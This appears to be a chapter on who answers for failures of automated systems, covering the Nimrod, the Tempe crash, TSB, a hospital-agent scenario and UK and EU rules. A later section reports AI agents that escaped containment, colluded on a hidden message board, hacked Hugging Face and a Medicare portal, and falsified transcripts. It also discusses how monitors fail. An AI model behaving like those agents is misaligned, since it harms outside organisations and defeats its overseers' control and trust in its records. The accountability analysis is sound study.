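The last two rules work together. Suppose a duty holder asks for a fire extinguisher in the part of the Nimrod where the fire began, and the ministry refuses to pay. He cannot install it himself. But if he thinks the risk is intolerable without it, he has to stop routine flights, and the ministry loses the use of the aircraft because it refused the money.

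These powers would not have saved XV230 if the duty holder had believed the safety case, because he would have seen no reason to stop the flying. Whether the role is more than a formality therefore has to depend on what the holder knows. The regulation treats experience of supervising flying as essential for operating and delivery duty holders, and requires the authority to endorse each appointment. They should also complete a course before they start. The operating duty holder must chair a group that examines the safety case's argument and evidence at least once a year, and the safety case must be reviewed again whenever responsibility for it passes to someone else. A companion rule, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1022*, adds that the senior operator who checks flying standards for an operating duty holder should be as separate as possible from the people responsible for delivering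 the flying.

Urgent military need can override the duty holder's authority. A commander in the field may order an aircraft to fly outside the limits the duty holder has set, but the commander then accepts the risk and has to justify the decision. Such an excursion should last no more than three days, except in the rarest circumstances. This arrangement follows the principle that whoever makes a decision should be accountable for it. Otherwise, the duty holder would remain accountable for a flight that someone else had ordered over her objection.

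RA 1020 sets out these powers but cannot show how often duty holders use them. A list of the flights they have stopped would be better evidence. Many duty holders also command the units whose flying they may have to stop. Their superiors may not pressure them about safety, but an officer hoping for promotion can often guess what a superior wants.

### The moral crumple zone

A role with real powers can still be a trap if the powers fail when the holder needs them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a *moral crumple zone*. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator takes the damage and the system and its makers keep their reputations.

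One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Years of automated flying had given them little practice at this, but public discussion concentrated on their mistakes.

The crash that people most often discuss in these terms happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber was testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, whose job was to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software kept changing how it classified her and lost the record of her path at each change, so it could not predict where she was going. It warned the driver too late, and the driver was distracted.

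Ryan and colleagues set the findings of the accident investigation beside what the law did about each. The rows that bear on the trap are these:

| Finding | Who was involved | Known legal duty | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver was not paying attention | Safety driver | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| There was little monitoring of the driver's attention | Uber | None | Not tested |
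| The risk analysis was inadequate | Uber | None known | Not tested |
| The automatic braking system was switched off | Uber | None known | Not tested |
| The safety culture was poor | Uber | None known | Not tested |
| State and federal oversight was lacking | Regulators and lawmakers | Not available | None |

Ryan and colleagues count all four of these failings at the company as possible causes of the fatal accident. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court, so no court decided whether it should answer for any of the failings. However, accident investigators did examine them in public, and a court might not have found against Uber.

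The driver is an imperfect example of someone who absorbs other people's blame, because watching the road was her job and she was not doing it. She might have braked in time if she had been watching, and it would be odd to say that she did nothing wrong. But lapses like hers are predictable. People who monitor a machine that nearly always works come to trust it and pay less attention, which researchers call *automation complacency*. Ryan and colleagues point out that Uber underestimated this, did not check whether its driver was alert, and gave her a warning system that left her almost no time to react. Under the substitution test, many other drivers in that seat would probably have been distracted sooner or later.

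The table also suggests why the driver was held legally responsible and the company was not. Her failing breached a known legal duty, but no such duty covered Uber's failing, and even its safety assessment was voluntary under the rules in force. When only the operator has a duty, only the operator will tend to be found in breach. The obvious remedy is to assign duties higher up as well, which is an argument for more named roles, not fewer.

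### Whether overseers catch errors

The Tempe driver had to notice rare errors in a system that was usually right, and rules on AI now require the same of officials, doctors and many others. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies required. He also thought the policies did harm, because an agency could defend faulty software by pointing to the human who was supposed to correct it. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

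Newer evidence gives little reason to relax that demand. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases with chatbot advice they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for those who received sound advice. Because the errors were deliberate, the result does not depend on how often current chatbots are wrong. But the trial was small, and the doctors were using the advice to reach a diagnosis rather than doing an assigned job of checking it.

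Overseers may also lose the skill they need because they work with the machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found growths in about 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and about 22 per cent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain the fall.

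The problem is worse when errors are rare. In the invented figures for the hospital's ordering agent, 2 of its 10,000 decisions a month are harmful and the reviewer checks 500. She meets a harmful decision about once every ten months, after passing some 5,000 sound ones. Her attention would almost certainly wander at times, and no one could tell from her record, because even a reviewer who approved everything unread would have about a 30 per cent chance of going a whole year without a harmful decision in her sample. A hospital that wants to know whether its reviewer catches errors has to plant some for her to find.

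### A named manager who did have to answer

The strongest evidence that named roles are more than formalities comes from banking. Since March 2016, Britain's senior managers regime has required banks to give named executives written statements of their responsibilities. At TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the project to move the bank onto a new computer system and for the bank's relationship with SABIS, the firm that was building and would run the system. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish parent company, and Abarca had previously run its Spanish arm.

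TSB moved its customers over one weekend in April 2018. Online banking, telephone banking and all 550 branches had serious problems almost immediately. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and the bank did not fully resolve it until December. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out what the regulator thought Abarca had done wrong.

The new system depended on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them. On 4 April SABIS asked the four it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. By the next day three had done so, and SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident. Most of the confirmations had caveats about unfinished tasks or tests, and they partly described what the firms expected to do rather than what they had done. SABIS did not pass the confirmations on to TSB at the time. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined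 them critically, and did not ask for an updated letter.

The board based its decision on a 972-page memorandum in which each executive stated that his or her department was ready. The statements were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. That paragraph ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the letter from SABIS.

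The regulator found he had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier. It set the fine at 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600. It then reduced the fine to £81,620 because he settled early. It made no finding that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly. The bank paid £48.65 million to two regulators, according to the Bank of England.

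A 972-page memorandum with identical statements closely resembles the Nimrod's safety case, and Abarca relied on a supplier's assurance much as the ministry did. The difference is that at TSB the regulator treated the signature as a commitment. It fined Abarca for telling the board he was satisfied when he had not done enough to find out, not merely because the migration had failed.

This is also hard to call a trap. Abarca designed and managed the project, and he had played a key part in postponing it the year before, which showed that he could delay it. The bank paid far more than he did. The comparison with Tempe is still imperfect, because both he and the safety driver settled their cases without a contested trial, and no tribunal compared his conduct with that of the colleagues who had signed the other statements.

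One decision does not show that the regime usually works this way. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a law firm's note on the case, reports 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, but an open investigation does not establish wrongdoing. The role also did not prevent the failure at TSB. A fine may make the next chief information officer read the subcontractors' confirmations, or it may make her collect 85 letters and file them, which is the kind of self-protection Haddon-Cave complains of when he describes managers wrapping themselves in procedure.

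### Conditions for a real role

These cases suggest that a role must meet seven conditions to be more than a formality. An organisation can test each condition before anything goes wrong.

| Condition | Test | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | The holder can halt the work without permission from anyone whose targets would suffer | A military duty holder can stop routine flights; the Tempe driver could brake, but could not get the automatic braking switched back on |
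| Information | The holder sees the evidence itself, and not only someone's assurance about it | Abarca relied on a letter about confirmations that SABIS had not passed on |
| Time | In a drill, a holder who receives a warning can act before the harm occurs | The warning in Tempe came too late |
| Competence | The holder knows the work at first hand and finds planted errors | The ministry let a relatively junior person manage the Nimrod's safety case |
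| Access to the top | The holder can reach whoever controls the money without going through a line manager, and has done so | Operating duty holders have a right of direct access to the head of their service |
| Manageable span | The number of things to check, multiplied by the time each one takes, fits into the working week | TSB depended on 85 subcontractors through a single supplier |
| Protection when objecting | Objections stay on record, and people who have made them have kept their jobs and prospects | Ryan and colleagues report that Uber's staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns; nobody can oblige a military duty holder to accept a risk |

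Meeting six of the conditions does not make up for failing the seventh. The Tempe driver had full authority to brake, but this was of little use without time to act. The members of the Nimrod project team had the reports and needed only to read them, but they worked under managers preoccupied with costs. Some conditions also conflict. If a hospital gives one person enough authority to stop all its agents, she may have far more to watch than she can manage. If it divides the job among ten people, none of them may be senior enough to stop anything.

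The conditions overlap with two of those for fair blame, knowledge and freedom. Information, competence, time and a manageable span affect what a duty holder could have known, while authority, access and protection affect whether she was free to act. An organisation that gives someone a duty without these things creates a breach for which she has a good excuse, and she will be blamed unfairly if nobody listens to it. She loses that excuse once the hospital provides them, and it can then fairly hold her to what she signed.

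Suppose the ward manager can spend 20 minutes every evening comparing one ward's shelf with the patient list. If the hospital saves money by giving her 12 wards, the comparisons will take four hours, and she will soon be signing forms for shelves she has not looked at. The hospital would then have to hire more people or let the agents do less, because rewriting her job description would not give her the time.

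## Allocating duties among people and AI agents

The seven conditions for a real role apply to one post at a time. A hospital could meet them all for each of its managers and still have nobody watching what its AI agents and the supplier's do together. To find such a gap, somebody has to set out the whole allocation of duties, including the work that software does, and check it for faults. Ryan and colleagues, from the computer science department and law school of the University of York, devised a method for doing this.

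### The York method

The method describes an arrangement in statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An *actor* can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An *occurrence* is a decision, an action or an omission. Actors also produce and use *resources*, such as a warning, a prediction or a set of training data. Labelled arrows in a diagram connect these and show who is responsible for what and in which sense (as a task, a legal duty or a moral obligation), who uses which resource, who is subordinate to whom, and who acts in someone else's place.

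The team that draws the diagram should include clinicians, software engineers, safety specialists and lawyers. They begin with the people and systems in daily operation, list what each does and relies on, and work back to whoever built, tested or supplied those things. Next they use seven guidewords to question each occurrence. Engineers have long used similar prompts to study hazards in industrial processes, for instance by asking what would happen if someone added too much of a chemical.

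| Guideword | Question about the occurrence |
|---|---|
| Insufficient | Does it meet only part of what the situation requires? |
| Misassigned | Is this the wrong actor for it? |
| Overloaded | Does the actor have too much to do? |
| Duplicated or conflicting | Do two actors do the same thing, or get in each other's way? |
| Missing | Does nobody do it? |
| Early or late | Does it happen at the wrong time or in the wrong order? |
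| Incorrect | Is anything else wrong with it? |

For each fault, the team works out what harm could follow, and then changes the task, moves it to another actor or adds a new one.

Ryan and colleagues tried this on a system they are building, which predicts whether a patient with diabetes has a high risk of complications such as a heart attack in the next six months. Its training data came from a database that staff at many clinics had maintained over the years. Its software tools came from various developers, who may not have designed them for uses where errors can injure people. Nobody had the task of checking the tools, so the team added that task. But several of the other corrections required the doctor to discuss each prediction with the patient, consult the system's explanation and give priority to her own expertise. Ryan and colleagues concede that this may overload her and make her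 a "liability sink", much like a moral crumple zone. Corrections can therefore create the problem they were meant to prevent if the team does not apply the guidewords to them too.

Experts have reviewed the analyses, but nobody has yet shown that the method prevents accidents. Ryan and colleagues could compare the diabetes diagram with a real accident if one happened, but it would be unethical to cause one to test the diagram.

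### The hospital's allocation

The table applies the guidewords to the hospital case. The first allocation is the one in force on the Thursday of the shortage.

| Occurrence | First allocation | Fault found | Corrected allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting needs and ordering drugs | Ordering agent | Late: it registers a transfer only when use rises the next day | Ordering agent, with notice of each transfer before the patient moves |
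| Deciding how late to order | Purchasing manager | Incorrect: one rule covers every drug, however urgent | Purchasing manager, with a larger reserve of urgent drugs |
| Testing the ordering agent | Vendor engineer | Insufficient: the hospital's records contain no shortage that coincides with a transfer | Vendor engineer, who also tests invented combinations |
| Checking the shelf | Ward manager | Insufficient: she compares it with a fixed minimum, not with the patients who are due | Ward manager, with the transfer list and the power to hold a transfer back |
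| Assigning beds | Bed agent | Conflicting: it can raise a ward's need for a drug while the ordering agent keeps the stock low | Bed agent, which needs a person's approval to move a patient who takes a scarce drug |
| Sharing out scarce boxes | Supplier's stock agent | Misassigned: it can rank open orders but not patients' needs | A pharmacist at the supplier for urgent drugs, the stock agent for the rest |
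| Approving the link between agents | Chief information officer | Early: he held one review before the link opened and none afterwards | Chief information officer, who repeats the review whenever either side changes an agent |
| Watching how the hospital's agents and the supplier's behave together | Nobody | Missing | Chief information officer and a named manager at the supplier, who share a record of shortages and can each suspend automatic orders |

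The last fault is the most serious, because somebody watching the agents together might have prevented the harm even if every other fault had remained. It is also the easiest to overlook, because the guideword "missing" applies only to listed occurrences that have no actor, and not to occurrences that nobody has thought of. A hospital team working alone would probably have drawn the supplier's stock agent as a resource called "overnight delivery", not as an actor with its own rules. The team is less likely to make this mistake if somebody from the supplier takes part, and if the team asks who watches both agents in each pair that can affect the same ward.

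Somebody also has to make sure that the missing task is assigned. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that we all share a responsibility for discovering common problems and for seeing that someone is given the task of solving them. This includes noticing early when individual actions combine badly, as they did in the hospital. Like Young's shared responsibility, this responsibility is easily neglected, but Apel allows institutions to take it over. In the hospital case, the obvious people to take it over are the managers on each side who agreed to link the agents.

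Applying the guidewords again to the last column shows that the chief information officer now has too many duties. He reviews every change, watches the agents and answers to families, and the agents keep trading at night while he is asleep. He could assign the job of watching the agents to a night manager who has the power to suspend automatic orders, as long as he keeps checking that she does it.

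### Why an agent has tasks but not duties

In three rows of the table, the occurrence is something that software does. On the York account, an AI system can have a task and cause harm by failing at it, but it cannot be morally accountable or liable because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers currently hold a similar view because they think AI systems lack freedom, the ability to act for reasons, and the higher-level intentionality needed to have beliefs about their own or others' beliefs.

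The difference between a task and a duty matters when a person or an AI agent fails. If the ordering agent fails to order, the hospital can correct, retrain or disconnect it without first deciding whether it had an excuse. The agent can produce a fluent apology on request, but it would probably do so just as readily for a shortage that had never occurred. If the purchasing manager ignores a warning about the agent, however, the patients can demand his reasons and resent him if he has none, because he owed them a duty, and that includes being answerable to them.

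So for each task an agent performs, some person must have a duty to the patients to see that it gets done. For the ordering agent, that person is the purchasing manager, and for the stock agent, it should be someone at the supplier. None of the four people in the hospital case was in charge of the bed agent, which is another omission the hospital needs to correct.

### What AI agents add to the problem of many hands

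Groups that include AI agents differ mostly in degree from the officials in Thompson's account of many hands, who were also numerous and worked for different departments. That difference still affects who can hold a duty.

*Speed* makes monitoring harder. The ward manager checks the shelf once an evening, but the stock agent can give away the last boxes in a fraction of a second, before anyone can step in. Care taken in advance therefore has to replace some of the monitoring. For example, the supplier could require a person's approval before the stock agent releases any of the last ten boxes of an urgent drug.

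Care also gets harder as the number of agents grows. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the hospital's three agents form 3 pairs and a hundred agents form 4,950. At an hour per pair, one person would need about three years to test them all, and would still miss a shortage that takes three agents to cause. A hundred agents form 161,700 groups of three, too many for anyone to test, so a realistic duty of care is to limit which agents can affect one another.

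Monitoring and repair are harder when agents have different owners. The hospital cannot inspect the supplier's agent, and after a shortage the supplier may change its allocation rules in a way that makes the hospital's new precautions against another shortage ineffective. An owner may also be the only party that knows its agent has harmed an outsider.

*Behaviour that appears only in interaction* makes care and repair harder. The vendor engineer can test the ordering agent thoroughly on its own and learn nothing about its effects when it runs alongside the other two. After a failure, no single agent has a defect to fix. Changing any one of the three could have kept a dose on the shelf, so each owner can reasonably suggest that another owner make the change.

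People in such a chain sometimes make up for its faults informally. A clerk at the supplier might have rung the hospital before sending the last boxes elsewhere, although no procedure required it. An agent does this only if somebody has designed or trained it to, so an organisation that replaces the clerk may lose a safeguard it didn't know it had.

### The attack on Hugging Face

All these difficulties arose in July 2026, when agents run by the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But METR's outside assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 of them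 communicated through an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

It is harder to say who had the duty to notice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report show that several groups of staff saw part of what was happening:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
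- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and began repairs. The leaders in charge of the response did not recognise that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant.
- On 7 July the evaluations resumed, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
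- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation. The next day it connected its agents with the attack, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

Some monitoring was in place, and the staff on call investigated alerts as assigned. But it seems that no one was responsible for making sure the agents stayed contained. Such a person would have heard from both the team in May and the staff in June. OpenAI already had an incident response plan, but it has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that these duties were vague before.

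The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so an alert about suspicious network activity was not in itself surprising, and other people on call might well have made the same decision on 27 June, though it looks bad in hindsight. Whether these staff deserve criticism depends on what else they knew and whether they had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it wrote "should have", which comes closer to admitting that somebody fell short of a standard.

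The duty of care had gaps too. The evaluation contained 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was unintentionally impossible. Someone could have been assigned to remove such tasks, or to give agents an acceptable way to stop and report them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for unintended methods.

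Some agents behaved as if they had duties of their own. OpenAI found that a few left after writing that the attack was unethical, while others noted that it was probably unauthorised but carried on. This makes it less obvious that software cannot act for reasons. But even if these agents did act for reasons, anyone who blamed them would have to explain what the blame could achieve. OpenAI locked away the model and began changing how it trains others, and neither step depends on what the agents deserved.

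The public still knows more about the agents than about the people. METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR admits it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. That access would help explain why agents misbehave, but investigators would also have to question the staff to find out why nobody stopped the agents.

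### Agents that monitor agents

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and it was assessing its own monitors.

Someone has to supervise a monitoring agent, just as the ward manager has to supervise a deputy. Suppose the hospital adds a fourth agent to watch the other three and a fifth to check the fourth, and each of these two misses 5 per cent of dangerous combinations. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1 in 400. If one vendor built both from the same model, they may miss the same 5 per cent, in which case the fifth agent adds nothing. Someone at the hospital has to find out whether their errors overlap.

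False alarms are another difficulty. If the fourth agent reviews 10,000 decisions a month, of which 2 are harmful, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for every 2 real ones. The manager who answers them will soon expect each alarm to be false.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A monitor is unreliable if the agents it watches can alter the records it reads, so somebody has to protect those records. Even METR's investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

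When software does the monitoring, people have the duties of choosing what it monitors, testing it with planted faults, protecting its records, answering its alarms, and deciding when to stop and restart the agents. OpenAI has defined the duty to answer alarms fairly precisely. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, responders would pause the evaluation even if nobody had yet confirmed a problem.

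OpenAI eventually wants software to shut agents down automatically in severe cases. People would then no longer have to answer an alarm in time, but they would still have to set the shutdown threshold and approve the restart. In a hospital, they would also need to decide who orders the drugs while the agents are off.

### The Medicare portal and the duty to inform

The duty of repair includes telling those affected as well as stopping the agents. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively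 minor".

OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises documents that the government later tabled in parliament, and reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past runs. The delay therefore apparently began with a failure of monitoring, since the company did not notice the breach for up to 55 days, and continued with a failure of repair, since it then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency.

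The message then went to an email address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. A duty to inform works properly only if someone has the job of receiving the information and passing it on.

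OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave much the same reason to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, but no longer defended the delay. He apologised and said the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported. He also said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, keep them up to date, and review its agents' testing back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach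 without the email.

Checking the facts for a day or two is reasonable, because false alarms waste other people's time, but someone else bears the risk of the delay. While OpenAI was checking, the portal presumably remained vulnerable, and the agency could not repair a weakness it did not know about. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's new framework for publishing such incidents puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication can protect a victim whose system is still open to attack, but it does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

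A better duty to inform would set one deadline for a short warning, as soon as anyone has good reason to suspect a breach, and a later one for the full explanation. Kwon's promise comes close to this, but it is a company's promise. Unless OpenAI assigns the duty to a particular post, it will be hard to tell who has neglected it if another warning comes late. The hospital and its supplier could add the same duty to their corrected allocation. The two managers who watch the agents would exchange telephone numbers, and each would have to call the other as soon as they suspected a problem, even before knowing what had gone wrong.

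## Rules that assign duties where a driver or operator used to be blamed

A company cannot drop a statutory duty the way it can drop a promise. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) is the clearest attempt to replace blame with such duties. Once the Act is fully in force, the person in the driving seat will no longer commit an offence because of how a self-driving car drives, and companies will owe duties instead. The Act is therefore a legal test of the claim that assigned duties can replace blame, though the test had barely begun by late 2026.

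When judging a rule of this kind, it helps to ask whether it assigns care, monitoring and repair, whether the duty holder has the means to fulfil the duty, and what happens when harm occurs without a breach of duty.

### Who owes what in a self-driving car

The Act covers vehicles that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally in stated places and conditions. A car drives itself, in the Act's sense, only if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in order to intervene at once. The Act creates three positions:

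- The *user-in-charge* sits where she could take control of the car but is not controlling it.
- The *authorised self-driving entity*, which will often be the manufacturer or the software developer, has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally.
- The *no-user-in-charge operator* has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them on journeys without a user-in-charge, such as a trip in a driverless taxi.

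Both companies have a responsibility for an outcome in Goodin's sense, and both must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to meet the requirements on them.

The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but she keeps a driver's other duties. For example, she must be sober and insured, and she commits an offence if she switches the system on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

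Her most important remaining duty is to take over when the car issues what the Act calls a *transition demand*. The car must do this in a way she can perceive, even if she has a disability, and give her enough time to prepare. It must keep driving safely in the meantime, alert her again when the time is up, and respond safely if she does nothing. The safety driver in Tempe did not get enough warning, and her car could not respond safely without her.

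### One collision

Suppose a woman is reading a novel while such a car drives her to work. The car misreads a temporary traffic light, goes through on red and breaks a cyclist's leg.

In an ordinary car, she would have been the obvious person to blame. She could have faced prosecution for ignoring the light and for careless or dangerous driving, and the cyclist would have claimed damages by showing she was negligent. Under the Act, she has committed no driving offence.

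The car, however, has committed a *traffic infraction*. The government decides whether a car has committed one by asking whether a person in control who did the same thing would have committed an offence, assuming nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. This resembles Himmelreich's test for a responsibility gap, which also puts an imaginary human in the machine's place. But Himmelreich's test is meant to show whether a responsible person is missing, whereas under the Act the government already has a company to deal with.

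The government can respond to the infraction by suspending the car's authorisation, ordering the self-driving entity to make similar infractions less likely, or fining it. It can also issue a *redress notice*, which requires the entity to put right or compensate for the harm. The government can take any of these measures even if the entity broke no requirement, so a company that tested its software as thoroughly as anyone could may still have to pay.

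The cyclist can claim from the car's insurer without waiting for a redress notice, which the government may decide not to issue. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by a London law firm, explains that a 2018 Act makes the insurer liable for accidents that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The cyclist does not have to prove that anyone was negligent. If his losses come to £40,000 and he was a quarter to blame because he had no lights, he receives £30,000.

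Small changes to the story move the responsibility elsewhere.

| What changes | The person in the seat | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| The car asks her to take over, and she reads on until the time is up | She loses her immunity for what happens next, unless the car failed to cope safely with her inaction | The self-driving entity is open to sanctions if the car failed to cope |
| She takes over in time, but the car's earlier mistake makes the crash unavoidable | She remains immune if she then drives as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect | The self-driving entity is open to sanctions if the mistake was an infraction |
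| The car is an empty taxi, and its operator has ignored a warning about a dirty sensor | There is nobody in the seat | The operator is open to sanctions if ignoring the warning broke its licensing requirements |

The first row confirms Nussbaum's point that neglecting a duty leads back to blame. The woman can again be blamed for what she failed to do after a fair warning, but not for a mistake the car made while she was entitled to read.

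The hardest case is when the car drives perfectly. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van, and the car brakes as hard as it can but still hits her. A careful human driver would have committed no offence, so there is no infraction and no ground for sanctions. He would not have been negligent either, so his insurer would probably have paid the child nothing. The 2018 Act might help her, since she would not have to prove negligence, but it is unclear whether a car that drove faultlessly has "caused" the accident.

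How often this happens will depend partly on the safety standard. The Act requires the government to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than matching the average driver, but a car that meets this standard can still injure people.

### The person who answers for the information

The duties described so far fall on companies. The Act also allows the government to require each company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information the company gives the government. The individual must consent to the nomination.

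If the company then provides false safety information or withholds information it had to provide, the nominated individual commits the offence too. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The individual cannot rely on the company's defence and has to prove the same about her own conduct. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

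The role is sensibly narrow, since one person cannot ensure that thousands of cars drive well but might be able to keep her company honest about how they drive. A person in her position at BAE Systems would have had a strong reason to check whether the Nimrod's hazards had really been closed. But the section on nomination does not require the company to give her access to its test results or the power to hold back a report she doubts. Unless the regulations add these requirements, a company could nominate someone who has to trust what the engineers tell her, as Abarca trusted his supplier.

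The Act makes it somewhat easier for other staff to be candid. The government can require a company to produce employees for questioning, and prosecutors generally cannot use an employee's answers against him at a criminal trial. The main exceptions are trials for giving false information, withholding it or obstructing an investigation.

### What was in force in late 2026

The collision could not yet have happened as described. The government may not authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, and without an authorised vehicle nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity. The official version of UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, revised to 12 June 2026, still marked all of Part 1 as not in force, including the companies' duties and the sanctions against them.

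The government consulted on a draft of the safety principles until 9 September. In its note *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade association techUK expects a further consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year. Anthony Gold's article gives late 2027 as the planned date for the full set of regulations.

The part on permits for passenger services is further ahead. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that most of it came into force on 15 May 2026. The section on civil sanctions did not, so the government could grant permits before it could use those sanctions against holders who broke the rules. In London, the local transport authority must also consent to each permit. No European city had a fully driverless passenger service by October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s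 driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in self-steering taxis in London on 3 September, with a licensed safety driver at the wheel. Popa (2026) pointed out in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars ran under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver, and that no one had yet used the new permit route.

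A pedestrian hit by one of these taxis may be worse off than the cyclist in the example. According to Anthony Gold, the safety driver's presence appears to rule out compensation under the 2018 Act, because a person is supposed to be monitoring the car. The pedestrian might then have to prove that the driver should have intervened or that the car was defective. The driver has no immunity either. Until the new duties apply, he is in much the same position as the safety driver in Tempe, legally required to notice when a usually reliable system makes a mistake.

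### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 keeps a person as overseer and gives organisations duties to make the oversight work. These duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first.

Article 14 requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

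Under Article 26, a *deployer*, meaning an organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous, and report serious incidents. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

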